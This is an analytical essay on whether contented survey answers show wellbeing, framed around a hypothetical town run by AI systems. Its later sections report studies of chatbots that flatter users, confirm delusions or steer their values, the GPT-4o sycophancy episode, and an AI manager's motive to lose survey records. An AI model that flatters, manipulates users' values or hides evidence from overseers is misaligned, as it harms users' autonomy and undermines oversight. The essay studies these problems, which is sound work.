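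Someone who loses a job usually finds another, and a widow may make new friends or remarry, so their circumstances improve and their satisfaction recovers. A man who stays out of work is still in the situation that made him unhappy, much like the poor Germans. On this evidence, people are better at getting over a loss than at getting used to a bad condition that continues.

The town's residents may mind their condition less than poor Germans and unemployed men mind theirs, even though it is also lasting. Poor Germans and unemployed men live among people who are better off, and are constantly reminded of it. Clark found in *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003) that unemployed people in Britain were less unhappy when more of the people around them were out of work. In the town, everybody lost the power to overrule the AI systems on the same day, so residents can't compare themselves with neighbours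 who still vote.

For *Making the Best of a Bad Situation* (2001), Robert Biswas-Diener and Ed Diener interviewed 83 people in Calcutta who lived in slums, did sex work or lived on the streets. Most of their neighbours were as poor as they were. On a scale from 1 to 3, where 2 was neutral, they rated their lives as a whole at 1.93 on average. They were more positive about particular parts of life, such as their friends and families. Biswas-Diener and Diener thought that close relationships partly explained why they were more satisfied than an outsider might expect. The two researchers later found that homeless people in Calcutta gave slightly positive ratings while homeless people in California and Oregon gave slightly negative ones, although the Americans had more access to food and shelter.

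The Calcutta studies had small samples and didn't follow people over time, so they can't show whether anyone had adapted or had always felt that way. Still, people in extreme poverty did not rate their lives as highly as comfortable people do, even when their neighbours were equally poor. If the town's residents were hungry or ill, a yearly score of 8 would be surprising.

None of these studies isolates the residents' loss of control. Poverty and disability restrict what people can do, but they also bring cold rooms, pain and worry about bills, and the town has eliminated most of those. Unemployment is perhaps the nearest case, because people lose their standing and daily purpose as well as their wages. Residents might go on minding the loss of control if it made their lives worse, but the poverty figures don't show that they would, and nobody has followed comfortable people for twenty years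 after they lost control.

### A changed scale or a changed life

Suppose Ruth answered 6 in the town's first survey and answers 8 ten years later. Her life may have improved, perhaps because she has made friends or her husband's treatment has worked. Or her life may feel the same as before, and she may now give an ordinary life an 8. Disability researchers face this problem constantly. A woman who has learnt to use a wheelchair and found work she can do from it has a better life than she had in the month after her accident, and it would be silly to treat her higher score as an illusion.

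Anchoring vignettes are short descriptions of imaginary people, whom survey respondents rate on the same scale as themselves. Since a description stays the same, a change in how someone rates it suggests a change in how she uses the scale. For example, a survey could ask Ruth, a hypothetical respondent, to rate herself and Paul, who has a warm home, a steady job, a good friend nearby, and a bad back that keeps him awake some nights.

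| | First survey | Ten years later, if only her scale has changed | Ten years later, if her life has improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Ruth | 6 | 8 | 8 |

In the middle column, Ruth is still one point above Paul, so her apparent gain comes from using higher numbers for everybody. In the last column, she is three points above him, and the gain looks real. The investigator would then have to ask about her health, friends and work to find out where it came from.

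Gary King, Christopher Murray and colleagues introduced the method in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004). One of their examples is unusually close to the town's situation. People in China and Mexico rated how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans, although Mexicans had recently voted out a party that had governed for some seventy years. Respondents also rated an imaginary man who has no clean drinking water, can't vote, thinks that nobody in the government cares, and suffers in silence. More than 40 per cent of the Chinese respondents gave themselves less say than they gave him. After King and colleagues corrected for this, the Mexicans had higher ratings than the Chinese.

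The town's residents might likewise answer that they have "a lot of say" because the AI systems always reply politely to their objections. The investigator could compare that answer with a vignette about someone in a self-governing city who helps vote out a housing committee.

The correction assumes that people rate themselves by the standards they apply to the imaginary person, and that everyone understands the description in the same way. The first assumption may fail if people are kinder to strangers or prouder of themselves. Teresa Bago d'Uva and colleagues tested both assumptions in *Slipping Anchor?* (2011), using older English people's ratings of their memory and mobility, for which objective measurements were also available. Most of the tests rejected both assumptions. Using vignettes is better than making no correction, but a corrected score may still be wrong.

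Adaptive preferences cause a further difficulty because they can change what a person thinks of a life as well as the number she gives it. Suppose Clara rates two imaginary women before the takeover and again after her five years of comfort. Anna runs her own affairs and is often tired. Beth lives comfortably under managers whom she can't overrule. Clara first gives Anna 8 and Beth 5, then later gives Anna 4 and Beth 9. Stretching or shifting the scale would leave Anna above Beth, so Clara has changed her mind about which life is better.

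A researcher who used only one vignette could easily miss this. If the survey described only Beth, Clara's rating of her would rise from 5 to 9, and the researcher would treat the rise as a more generous use of the numbers and subtract it from Clara's own score. That would hide the change he was looking for. He could detect it with pairs of vignettes that differ in how much control the people in them have, if someone had collected ratings before the change. He could not tell from those ratings whether Clara had learnt something, resigned herself, or been influenced by her assistant.

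### How much a contented answer is worth

The more deprived people adapt, the weaker a report of contentment becomes as evidence that someone is well off, though it doesn't necessarily become worthless. In an invented example, 8 in 10 well-off people report contentment, and so do 7 in 10 deprived people who have adapted. If an outsider thinks a stranger is equally likely to be well off or deprived, then learning that he reports contentment should raise her confidence that he is well off from 50 per cent to only 53, because 80 of every 150 contented strangers would be well off. If the deprived people hadn't adapted and only 2 in 10 of them reported contentment, her confidence should rise to 80 per cent.

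Complaints are better evidence than contented answers. With the first set of figures, 2 in 10 well-off people and 3 in 10 deprived people report being discontented, so a complaint should lower the outsider's confidence from 50 per cent to 40. A contented answer shifts it by only about three points. A few discontented residents might therefore be more informative, person for person, than a large number of contented ones.

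The panel studies suggest that contented answers can be weak evidence about people's circumstances even when people have hardly adapted to them. Suppose that satisfaction follows a bell-shaped curve and that 80 per cent of people without a disability count as contented. If disability lowered everyone's satisfaction by 0.40 standard deviations, the smallest drop that Lucas found, 67 per cent of disabled people would still count as contented. With the largest drop, 1.27 standard deviations, 33 per cent would. For an outsider who thought a stranger equally likely to have a disability or not, a contented answer would raise the chance of no disability from 50 per cent to 54 per cent in the first case and 71 per cent in the second. Because people's satisfaction varies for so many reasons, one person's answer is seldom strong evidence about any single condition she lives under.

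A large survey would fix that problem if someone knew what percentages to expect. With 1,000 answers, chance would seldom move the result by more than three points, so it would be easy to tell a town where 80 per cent of people are content from one where 70 per cent are. But nobody knows what percentage of comfortable people would say they are content after adapting to having no control. If it could be anything from 60 to 95, a result of 80 could come from a town where people have adapted in this way or from one where they haven't, and surveying another 10,000 people wouldn't show which.

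### What people wanted in 2025

It would help to have a record of what people wanted before they had lived under AI management for long. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, collected something of the kind in June 2025, when it surveyed about 5,000 adults in the United States for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*. About six in ten said they would like more control over how AI is used in their own lives, though nearly three-quarters would let it help them at least a little with everyday tasks. Many were happy for it to forecast the weather or help develop medicines, but about two-thirds said it should play no part in judging whether two people could fall in love, and a slightly larger share wanted it kept out of advice about faith.

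These Americans had mostly used AI as a tool and had never lived in anything like the town. If Americans in 2045 said they did not want control over AI, the poll would help to show that wants had changed since 2025, but not why. People might have learnt that the systems were trustworthy, or given up on an option they no longer had.

The poll also left out what people would give up for more control. Someone who would like more control might still trade it for a clinic with no queue, as Ruth did, and a question about control alone can't distinguish her from her brother. Investigators would get a better record by asking people how much comfort they would give up to keep a vote on the systems' decisions, and by repeating the questions with the same people every few years. Someone other than the AI systems would also need to keep the original answers, since a manager judged by satisfaction would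 have a motive to lose them.

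## Testimony from people in restricted lives

People who know that a manager reads their answers may choose them carefully. We have assumed so far that the town's residents answer sincerely and without fear. The same assumption about enslaved people in the United States would have been badly wrong.

### What enslaved people told strangers

Frederick Douglass escaped from slavery in Maryland in 1838 and became one of its best-known opponents. His *Narrative of the Life of Frederick Douglass, an American Slave* (1845) describes Colonel Lloyd, who owned so many people that he and they did not always recognise each other. Lloyd met a man on the road, learned that he was one of his own slaves, and asked whether the colonel treated him well. The man, not recognising him, said no, and that the colonel worked him too hard. A few weeks later the overseer told the man he was being handed over to a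 slave trader from Georgia for finding fault with his master, and he never saw his family again.

Douglass writes that, partly because of such cases, enslaved people "almost universally say they are contented" when asked, and say that their masters are kind. Slaveholders had also sent spies among them to find out what they thought.

Douglass could not remember ever telling a stranger that his master was unkind. He did not think he was exactly lying, because he was comparing his master with other slaveholders in the neighbourhood. He also describes enslaved people from different plantations quarrelling over whose master was better, although they cursed their masters at other times. So a man who said "my master is kind" might have been afraid, judging by a very low standard of kindness, or showing off, while still wanting to be free as much as ever.

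Defenders of slavery took enslaved people's apparent contentment as real. George Fitzhugh, a Virginian lawyer, wrote in *Cannibals All!* (1857) that the enslaved people of the South were the happiest in the world and, in some sense, the freest. Douglass was astonished to meet Northerners who thought the singing on plantations proved that enslaved people were happy. He says that they sang most when they were most unhappy, and that singing relieved them as crying does.

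Masters did sometimes try to produce real contentment. Douglass noticed that whenever his conditions improved, he became more eager to escape and started making plans. He concluded that "to make a contented slave, it is necessary to make a thoughtless one", who sees nothing inconsistent in slavery and feels that it is right. One method he describes is the holiday between Christmas and New Year. Masters encouraged enslaved people to spend it drunk, and even bet on who could drink the most whisky. After a week, many went back to the fields feeling that liberty was hardly better than slavery. Douglass considered the custom a fraud, meant to disgust people with freedom by giving them a bad experience of it.

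If other people react to comfort as Douglass did, twenty years of good clinics and safe streets should have left the town's residents wanting more freedom. That would make their contentment a little surprising, and an interviewer would want to know whether anything discourages them from thinking about how they are governed. But Douglass was an exceptional man who had longed for freedom since childhood, and he was comparing better and worse treatment under an owner who took his wages.

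### Public and private answers

James Scott, a political scientist who had lived among Malaysian rice farmers, generalised the point in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990). The book's epigraph is an Ethiopian proverb about a wise peasant who bows deeply and silently farts as the great lord passes. Scott calls what subordinates say in front of the powerful the "public transcript", and what they say among themselves, out of earshot, the "hidden transcript".

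Scott doubts that subordinates usually believe in their own subordination. He distinguishes two versions of the claim that they do. In the "thick" version, they accept the values that justify their position, so a serf thinks he deserves to be a serf. In the "thin" version, they think only that their position cannot be changed. Scott rejects the thick version for nearly all cases. He finds the thin version more plausible but still mistaken as a general account, because peasants and slaves who had never seen another social order could easily imagine their own reversed.

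Scott's view is hard to test because he tends to treat deference as acting and grumbling as sincere. People also perform for their friends, and a farmhand who thought the landlord a decent man might not say so in the tavern. The view also doesn't fit Nussbaum's women near Mahabubnagar very well, since they lacked information and were not suppressing a complaint about the water. Scott's evidence is much better for people whose masters humiliate them daily than for people who have never met the official responsible for their wells.

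Scott allows exceptions. Subordinates may come to accept the arrangement if many of them can expect to hold power themselves one day, as the young do in societies ruled by elders. They may also accept it if the powerful keep them apart and watch them so closely that they cannot talk freely anywhere. Residents of the town meet whenever they like, but if an assistant is present in every kitchen, they may have no place out of earshot. By Scott's theory, sincere acceptance would then be more likely there than on a plantation. An outsider would also have no private conversation to compare with the public one.

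People may report contentment they don't feel whenever a ruler can hear their answers, even if none of them has adapted to their circumstances. This can happen even if the ruler has never punished anybody. A resident may claim to be content simply because the AI systems that read the survey also assign flats, and the resident isn't sure whether survey answers affect the assignments.

Survey researchers use a method called randomised response to measure discontent that people may be hiding. Each resident tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, she writes "discontented" whatever she feels, and if it lands tails, she writes the truth. Suppose 20 per cent are really discontented. Half of all residents will write "discontented" because of the coin, and so will a fifth of the other half, which makes 60 per cent. An investigator who sees 60 per cent can work backwards to 20, but can't tell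 whether any particular resident who wrote "discontented" meant it. If only 5 per cent admitted to being discontented on the ordinary form, about three-quarters of the discontented residents must have been hiding it.

The method works only if residents believe that nobody can see the coin, and in this town they may not. It also detects only what people conceal, so it would not help with Tomas, who would write "contented" on either form.

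### When outsiders refuse to believe it

A reader of Douglass may start to disbelieve anyone who claims to be content with a life the reader would not want. Disabled people often meet this disbelief. For *The disability paradox* (1999), Albrecht and Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people at length. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3 per cent said their quality of life was good or excellent. Both those who called their lives good and those who called them poor tended to explain their answer by whether body, mind and spirit were in balance and whether they got on with the people around them.

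Outsiders expect restricted lives to be much worse than the people living them report. *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'* (Gill, 1999), a compilation for the campaign group Not Dead Yet, cites a survey in which 86 per cent of people paralysed by high spinal injuries rated their quality of life as average or better. Only 17 per cent of emergency staff thought they would give that rating after such an injury. The group opposes assisted suicide and chose its figures to support its case, and "average or better" isn't a high rating, but the gap is still very large.

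The most extreme case is locked-in syndrome, in which people are fully conscious but cannot speak or move their limbs, and may communicate only by blinking or moving their eyes. For *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome* (2011), Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues wrote to 168 members of a French patients' association. Patients rated their lives from −5 (the worst period of their lives) to +5 (the best period before the syndrome). This scale makes it harder for patients to score highly just by comparing themselves with other patients. The researchers counted 0 and above as happy. By that measure, 72 per cent were happy, with a median of +3, while the unhappy minority had a median of −4.

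| Result | People | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Happy (0 to +5) | 47 | 28% |
| Unhappy (−1 to −5) | 18 | 11% |
| Replied, but left out key answers | 26 | 15% |
| Did not reply | 77 | 46% |

The 72 per cent is 47 out of 65 patients, and leaves out 103 others who were invited. The true share of happy patients could be anywhere from 28 per cent, if all of those 103 were unhappy, to 89 per cent, if all were happy. Neither extreme is likely, but patients who left out key answers had more pain and less schooling than the rest, and Bruno and colleagues think most of the biases made the group look happier than it was. Patients also needed a helper to fill in the form, and if they depended on that person for care, they may not have wanted to say they were miserable.

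Patients who had been locked in for longer were happier, perhaps because they had adapted, or perhaps because unhappy patients died sooner. Only half of the happy group wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped. Bruno and colleagues admit that this complicates the patients' reports of happiness. It doesn't refute those reports, since a person can enjoy her life and still not want to be resuscitated, and only four of the 59 patients who answered a question about euthanasia wished for it. Researchers would have to ask the happy patients who didn't want resuscitation to explain their reasons.

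Even on the most pessimistic reading, 47 people in a condition that many healthy people would call worse than death rated their lives at or above the midpoint of their own scale. Their answers are compatible with the lasting drop in satisfaction that panel studies find after disability.

### Barnes's objection

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, who is disabled, thinks outsiders are usually wrong to explain such answers away. She argues in *Precis of The Minority Body*, a summary of her 2016 book, that physical disability does not by itself make a life better or worse. She accepts that a disability can make a particular person's life worse when combined with other things, and that some of its effects would be harmful even in a much fairer society.

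Barnes argues against Nussbaum's version of adaptive preferences, in which a preference is suspect only if it is for something worse. To call a deaf woman's contentment adaptive, a critic must already assume that a deaf life is worse. But the woman's own testimony is evidence on that question, so the critic dismisses the evidence by assuming the answer. Barnes adds that one could dismiss gay people who are happy to be gay, or women who are happy to be women, in the same way. She regards dismissing disabled people like this as "testimonial injustice", Miranda Fricker's term for giving someone's word too little credit out of prejudice.

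Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ..." Reasoning?*, sympathises with Barnes but thinks her argument proves less than she hopes. A sceptic who believes that deafness is bad and being gay is not can attribute deaf people's contentment to adaptive preferences without doing the same for gay people. The sceptic won't persuade anyone who disagrees, but may still be reasonable. Marsh also mentions hermits who say that having no wish for company is just another way to be. Many people would doubt them but couldn't give a good argument for it. If being wrong about minorities in the past obliges us to believe disabled people now, it seems to oblige us to believe the hermits too.

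Marsh's more useful point is that testimony has different authority for different claims. A woman deaf from birth knows whether she is happy and whether she values being deaf. She is less able to judge whether hearing would have made her happier, because she has never had it, and even less able to judge how deaf people in general are doing. Some disabled people give quite different testimony. Marsh quotes Ellen Painter Dollar, who has a condition that makes her bones break easily. Dollar says that she hates her disability but not her life, a distinction that a rating of her life as a whole would not show.

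By the same reasoning, Ruth is an authority on whether she likes her life, but her granddaughter cannot know from experience that she would be no happier with a vote. Ruth's brother has never lived under AI management, so he cannot know from experience how happy he would be under it.

Marsh nevertheless thinks people should put more trust in what disabled people say about their own lives. If ordinary psychology can keep millions of disabled people from noticing that their lives are bad, it can do the same to the sceptic, who has also adapted to plenty of things. And if the sceptic is wrong, she has needlessly insulted and hurt people.

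Begon's *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) reports that Barnes trusts preferences that arise from what a person is like in herself, such as her sex or disability, but allows distrust of those that arise from social wrongs, such as a kidnap victim's fondness for the kidnapper. The AI systems' power over Clara isn't a fact about her body, so Barnes's defence of disabled people doesn't automatically cover her. The point about circularity still applies, though. A critic who calls Clara's contentment adaptive because life without self-rule is worse can't then use that diagnosis to show that it is worse. He needs other evidence, such as the death rates Sen used to check reports of illness.

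Begon's own reply divides adaptive preferences into two kinds. Some are a poor guide to what is good for the person, and others to what she is entitled to. The fox's preference is of the first kind, since he would be better off if he wanted the grapes and got them, but he has no right to them. Sen's widows have preferences of the second kind. A widow who goes hungry to feed her children may be making a sensible trade-off of the kind Khader describes, but her satisfaction doesn't show that she is owed less food than a widower. So an outsider can deny that someone's contented answer settles what she is owed without calling her irrational. He may cause some offence even so, since Begon's later chapter *Disability, rationality, and justice* still describes both kinds of preference as nonautonomous.

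Begon proposes that, when deciding what people are owed, we should discount a person's rejection of an important opportunity if she has never had it. This test discounts the granddaughter's view of self-government. Clara's case is harder because she once had self-government and so knows what she is rejecting, but she formed her present preference after losing it, and Begon also says that a preference formed without the opportunity is suspect. Begon's two statements of the test agree about people who never had an opportunity but conflict about people who had it and lost it.

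### Young people who turned down university

When people turn down education, it's often unclear whether anything has gone wrong, whereas critics who doubt disabled people's accounts of their lives at least know which life they think is worse. *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* (Watts, 2009) discusses a project on young people who had rejected higher education. Burchardt's figures on British teenagers couldn't show why any one of them left school, but talking to people can help explain such choices.

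Watts argues that researchers should distinguish adapting the means to a good life from adapting its ends. A hypothetical nineteen-year-old, Dan, repairs motorcycles and says that university is a waste of time. If he wants skilled work that he enjoys and a decent wage, and the workshop gives him both, he has adapted only the means. If he once wanted to design engines, learned that his family could not support him through a degree, and now says, sounding much like Tomas, that designing engines is for people who never get their hands dirty, he has adapted his ends.

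The two versions of Dan might give identical answers about university, and a real Dan might fit both descriptions. He could love the workshop, have given up on engine design for lack of money, and be right that a degree would have bored him. Sen considers what people have reason to value as well as what they do value, but Dan has good reasons to value motorcycles whichever story is true. Watts therefore wants assessors to weigh how much each achievement and freedom matters in the person's life. In Dan's case, they would need to find out how much the freedom to go to university matters to him.

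### What an interviewer should ask

An interviewer in the town could start by asking a resident what alternatives she knows of, then have her describe one before asking whether she would like it. Clara could talk for an hour about running her own affairs, including the quarrels. Ruth's granddaughter might say only that there would probably be queues. Her lack of interest in self-government would then be much less informative, though her contentment wouldn't be false for that reason. Dan's answer would be more informative if he could say what engineering students do all day.

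The interviewer also needs to know who will hear the answer and who the resident thinks will hear it. People may misreport their happiness for reasons other than fear. The Reeve Foundation's *The Disability Paradox Explained*, about a film whose presenter has brittle bones, raises the possibility that some disabled people appear happy in public to fend off judgement but are miserable in private. Someone applying for a disability benefit has an incentive to appear less happy than they are. If Ruth says 8 to the systems, to her brother and to an old friend on a walk, she probably means it.

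Interviewers can also ask people what they want for their children, since people who have accepted their own lives may not accept the same life for a child. If Tomas says that bakers have no life, but also says he would be delighted if his son got a bakery, he has revealed something that the survey missed. The question can mislead, because parents often hope only for what they think their children can get, or want them to live nearby. A mother who wants her daughter to have the same life as hers may love that life or may be unable to picture another.

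The last question is whether the speaker has tried both ways of living. Someone who went deaf as an adult and says that deafness is no worse can compare the two from experience, and Marsh gives her word more weight for that reason. But the trial has to be fair. The drunken holidays Douglass describes gave enslaved people a sort of freedom that their masters had designed to put them off being free. If the AI systems offered Clara a month of self-rule with no staff, no budget and a burst water main, the interviewer could learn very little from her relief at going back.

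Ines could answer all of this without arousing suspicion. She knows about the coast, isn't afraid of anyone, and would like her children to grow beans. She has never lived by the sea, but that was also true when she wanted to move there. To find out what happened to her, the interviewer would have to ask when she stopped wanting to go and who she was talking to at the time. The interviewer would probably learn more from the assistant's records than from Ines.

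## Studies of people who use AI systems now

Nobody yet lives under AI management. People who use AI systems today can ignore the advice, switch to a rival product or stop using them, and their housing and medical care do not depend on these systems. The evidence about them therefore concerns small-scale versions of AI management: chatbots that give personal advice, feeds that choose what people see, and apps that direct people's work. One advantage of this evidence over testimony is that AI companies keep records of people's conversations with their chatbots.

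### A week of conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain worked at Anthropic, and their co-authors Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud worked elsewhere.

They count a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that she has inaccurate beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that are not authentically hers, or acts against her own values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her, without her noticing, into putting economic needs before the environment, or the reverse. Or she might still know and care about the forest, but submit a public comment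 that the chatbot wrote and that misstates her position.

A person's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured "disempowerment potential", the potential for a conversation to distort someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions. A small model first filtered out conversations where such distortion was hardly possible, such as most coding help. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the rest from none to severe, so no researcher had to read the conversations. Anthropic published the approximate rates.

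| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The risk also depends on the subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

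The rates are rough, and Sharma and colleagues warn readers against treating them as precise. Over 95 per cent of Claude's ratings were within one level of the human ratings, but that is a lenient standard on a scale with only four levels. A rater who called every severe case moderate would meet it.

In some of the severe cases, Claude agreed with users who believed that a conspiracy was stalking them or that they were prophets. In others, it called a user's partner toxic and said the user must leave. It also wrote complete romantic messages for users and told them how many hours to wait before sending them. Users had generally asked for this, and few pushed back. Anthropic concludes that they were giving up control voluntarily and that Claude was obliging them.

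These users aren't much like Ines, who never asked her assistant what she should want. They also aren't quite like the man who asks an expert in covert techniques to change his desires. Someone who asks whether her boyfriend is manipulating her wants an answer about him, and may not realize that the conversation could change what she expects from love.

### How people rated those conversations

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Sharma and colleagues applied the same disempowerment ratings to a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations with this feedback, dating from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential were more likely than average to get a thumbs-up. This held for beliefs, value judgements and actions.

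The researchers then looked at the much smaller number of conversations in which some distortion seemed to have actually happened, which they called "actualized" cases. Approval was still above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, but it was substantially below average when they had apparently made value judgements or taken actions that were not true to their values.

The way the researchers identified cases makes it doubtful that people can tell when a chatbot has led them to betray their values but can't tell when it has misled them about the facts. The researchers identified distorted action partly by remarks such as "it wasn't me", which picked out people who regretted what they had done. They identified distorted belief partly by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which already come close to expressing approval.

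Suppose 100 people send messages that go against their values, and 20 of them regret it and tell Claude. The researchers can detect only those 20, most of whom will probably give a thumbs-down. The other 80 may be delighted with the message, or may have complained to a friend instead. The researchers count their ratings only among the conversations with potential for distortion, where approval is high. They found no actualized distortion of value judgements in the December sample, but they say this should not reassure anyone, because people can lose track of their own values for years before they notice.

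The evidence still supports a more modest conclusion, that people can approve of a conversation that has misled them, and that their approval tends to fall once they recognise that something went wrong. In the town, Ines's score of 8 might therefore drop if she learned what her assistant had been doing, but there is no reason to expect it to drop before then.

The feedback has other limits. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, so a positive one may reflect a recipe Claude gave and not its judgment of the user's sister. The users never saw a more careful answer, so nobody knows how they would have rated one. People who give feedback may also differ from people who don't. The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, but the researchers could not tell whether Claude had changed, its users had changed, or different kinds of users were giving feedback.

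Developers often train a "preference model" on human ratings to predict which answers people will prefer, and then train the chatbot to score well with it. If users approve of disempowering answers, this process could encourage the chatbot to give them. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 made-up prompts that invited such answers. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write up to 32 answers to each prompt and picked the one that an Anthropic preference model scored highest. This did not change the share of disempowering answers much, so the model's scores neither reflected the apparent preference of Claude's users for such answers nor counteracted it.

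### Why a prisoner can count as empowered

Sharma and colleagues say that a person can be empowered in almost any situation. One of their examples is a prisoner with limited freedom, who is not situationally disempowered if he understands his circumstances and acts on his own values within them. They chose this definition partly because they could examine only single conversations. They distinguish situational disempowerment from the more lasting loss of power when people have fewer ways to influence the economy and the state.

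By this definition, Tomas may be fully empowered. The AI systems told him the truth about his chances, and he acts sensibly on what he now values. Losing the bakery and the vote doesn't make him less empowered. Clara could also be empowered, if her love of comfort is authentically hers. A town could therefore have no situational disempowerment even if its residents had no power to overrule anything.

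The definition fits Ines's case better, since her new values may not be authentic, but the method would probably have missed it. Her assistant mentioned the sea a little less and gardens a little more over two years, and a rater who saw any one of those conversations would have had no reason to rate it even as mild. The study shows that current chatbots sometimes have the opportunity to distort what people value. It contains no evidence about slow changes in what one person wants, or about what people feel when their options disappear.

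### Chatbots that take the user's side

A chatbot is sycophantic when it agrees with users or flatters them more than it should. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested eleven models and found that they endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than people did. One set of test cases consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models took the poster's side in 51 per cent of them.

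In one experiment, the researchers asked 800 Americans to each recall a real quarrel and discuss it with a chatbot for eight turns. Half got a chatbot that endorsed their behaviour and half got one that did not. On scales from 1 to 7, the first group rated themselves about one point more "in the right" and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things. They also rated the advice more highly, trusted the chatbot more, and were more likely to say they would use it again.

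In two further experiments, 1,605 people read about an invented quarrel and imagined being the person in the wrong. The results were similar. Telling people that the advice came from an AI system rather than a person did not change how they judged the quarrel, so a warning label would probably not help much. Participants often called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair".

These people had become more content with their own behaviour and with their adviser, without having behaved any better. But Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that approved with one that disapproved, and included no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference could come from people's discomfort at being told off.

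In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged what they said, or no chatbot, and followed them for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics on which the user might be about to do something unwise, so that flattery could do harm.

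By the end of the study, people who had used the flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their dealings with other people than those who had used the neutral one, averaging 5.51 against 5.70 on a scale from 1 to 7. They spent as much time with others as before, and were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family.

Ibrahim and colleagues think the flattering chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. People felt better understood by other humans than by the neutral chatbot, by 0.56 points, but the gap was only 0.13 points with the flattering one. A statistical analysis linked the narrower gap to the fall in satisfaction, but the researchers could not randomly assign people to feel understood, so this explanation is less certain than the fall itself.

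The fall is also small, at about a fifth of a point, and satisfaction with other people was not one of the study's main outcomes. If it is real, sour grapes does not predict it, because sour grapes means thinking less of something that is out of reach. These people could still see their friends whenever they liked, but thought a little less of them because something else had become easier. As with Ines and the coast, an assessor who listed what they were able to do would have found nothing missing.

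The subject of the survey also matters. Measuring only how people felt about their chatbot would have made the flattering version look like a success, since users felt more understood by it as the weeks went on. An AI managing a town could make the same mistake about itself if its yearly survey asked only how satisfied residents were with the AI systems. Their satisfaction might rise while they came to find their friendships more tiresome.

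In another of the experiments, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without labels and chose which one to go on talking to. Of these, 54.6 per cent chose the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Nearly half chose one of the other two, so not everyone simply wants to hear that they are right.

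Both research teams wrote or commissioned the flattery, so their results show how a sycophantic chatbot affects people, not how an average one behaves. Ibrahim and colleagues also used a model that is now old, a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anthropic says sycophancy has been declining from one generation of its models to the next, though it hasn't disappeared.

### Trials of longer use

People who talk to a chatbot for company often say that it helps them. To test whether it does, researchers have to compare them with similar people who do not use one. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, found few studies that do this. They describe a randomised trial by Fang and colleagues (2025) that compared different ways of talking to a chatbot, such as text and voice. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one is better than not using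 one.

Two other teams, led by Hannah Rose Kirk and Lennart Luettgau, ran randomised trials of sustained use in 2025. Sharma and colleagues report that neither found any lasting benefit to people's mental health or wellbeing. Luettgau's team found that people readily follow personal advice from AI but that it does not improve their wellbeing.

The three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues is probably the most useful trial here, although it concerned advice more than companionship. It included a group without a chatbot, but as Ruan and colleagues point out, its main comparisons are between the flattering and neutral chatbots. People consistently felt better straight after talking to the flattering chatbot, but the flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots did not differ in their effect on how good or bad people felt in general.

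People may enjoy their conversations with a chatbot, follow its advice and want to come back, yet be no happier a few weeks later. This is a reason to distrust enjoyment as a measure of benefit, but it is not evidence of harm, and a few weeks may be too short to reveal either. None of these trials covers someone like a lonely widower who has talked to the same chatbot every night for two years.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

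In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them absurdly. OpenAI withdrew the update. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

A second post, OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, explained that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including an extra training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes a passage in which OpenAI said it believed the changes together had weakened its main training signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company called this an early assessment, so other causes may have contributed.

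Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on a small number of users and looked at their ratings, which answers they preferred and how much they used it. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly "off". According to the newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the favourable results from ordinary users persuaded the company to go ahead.

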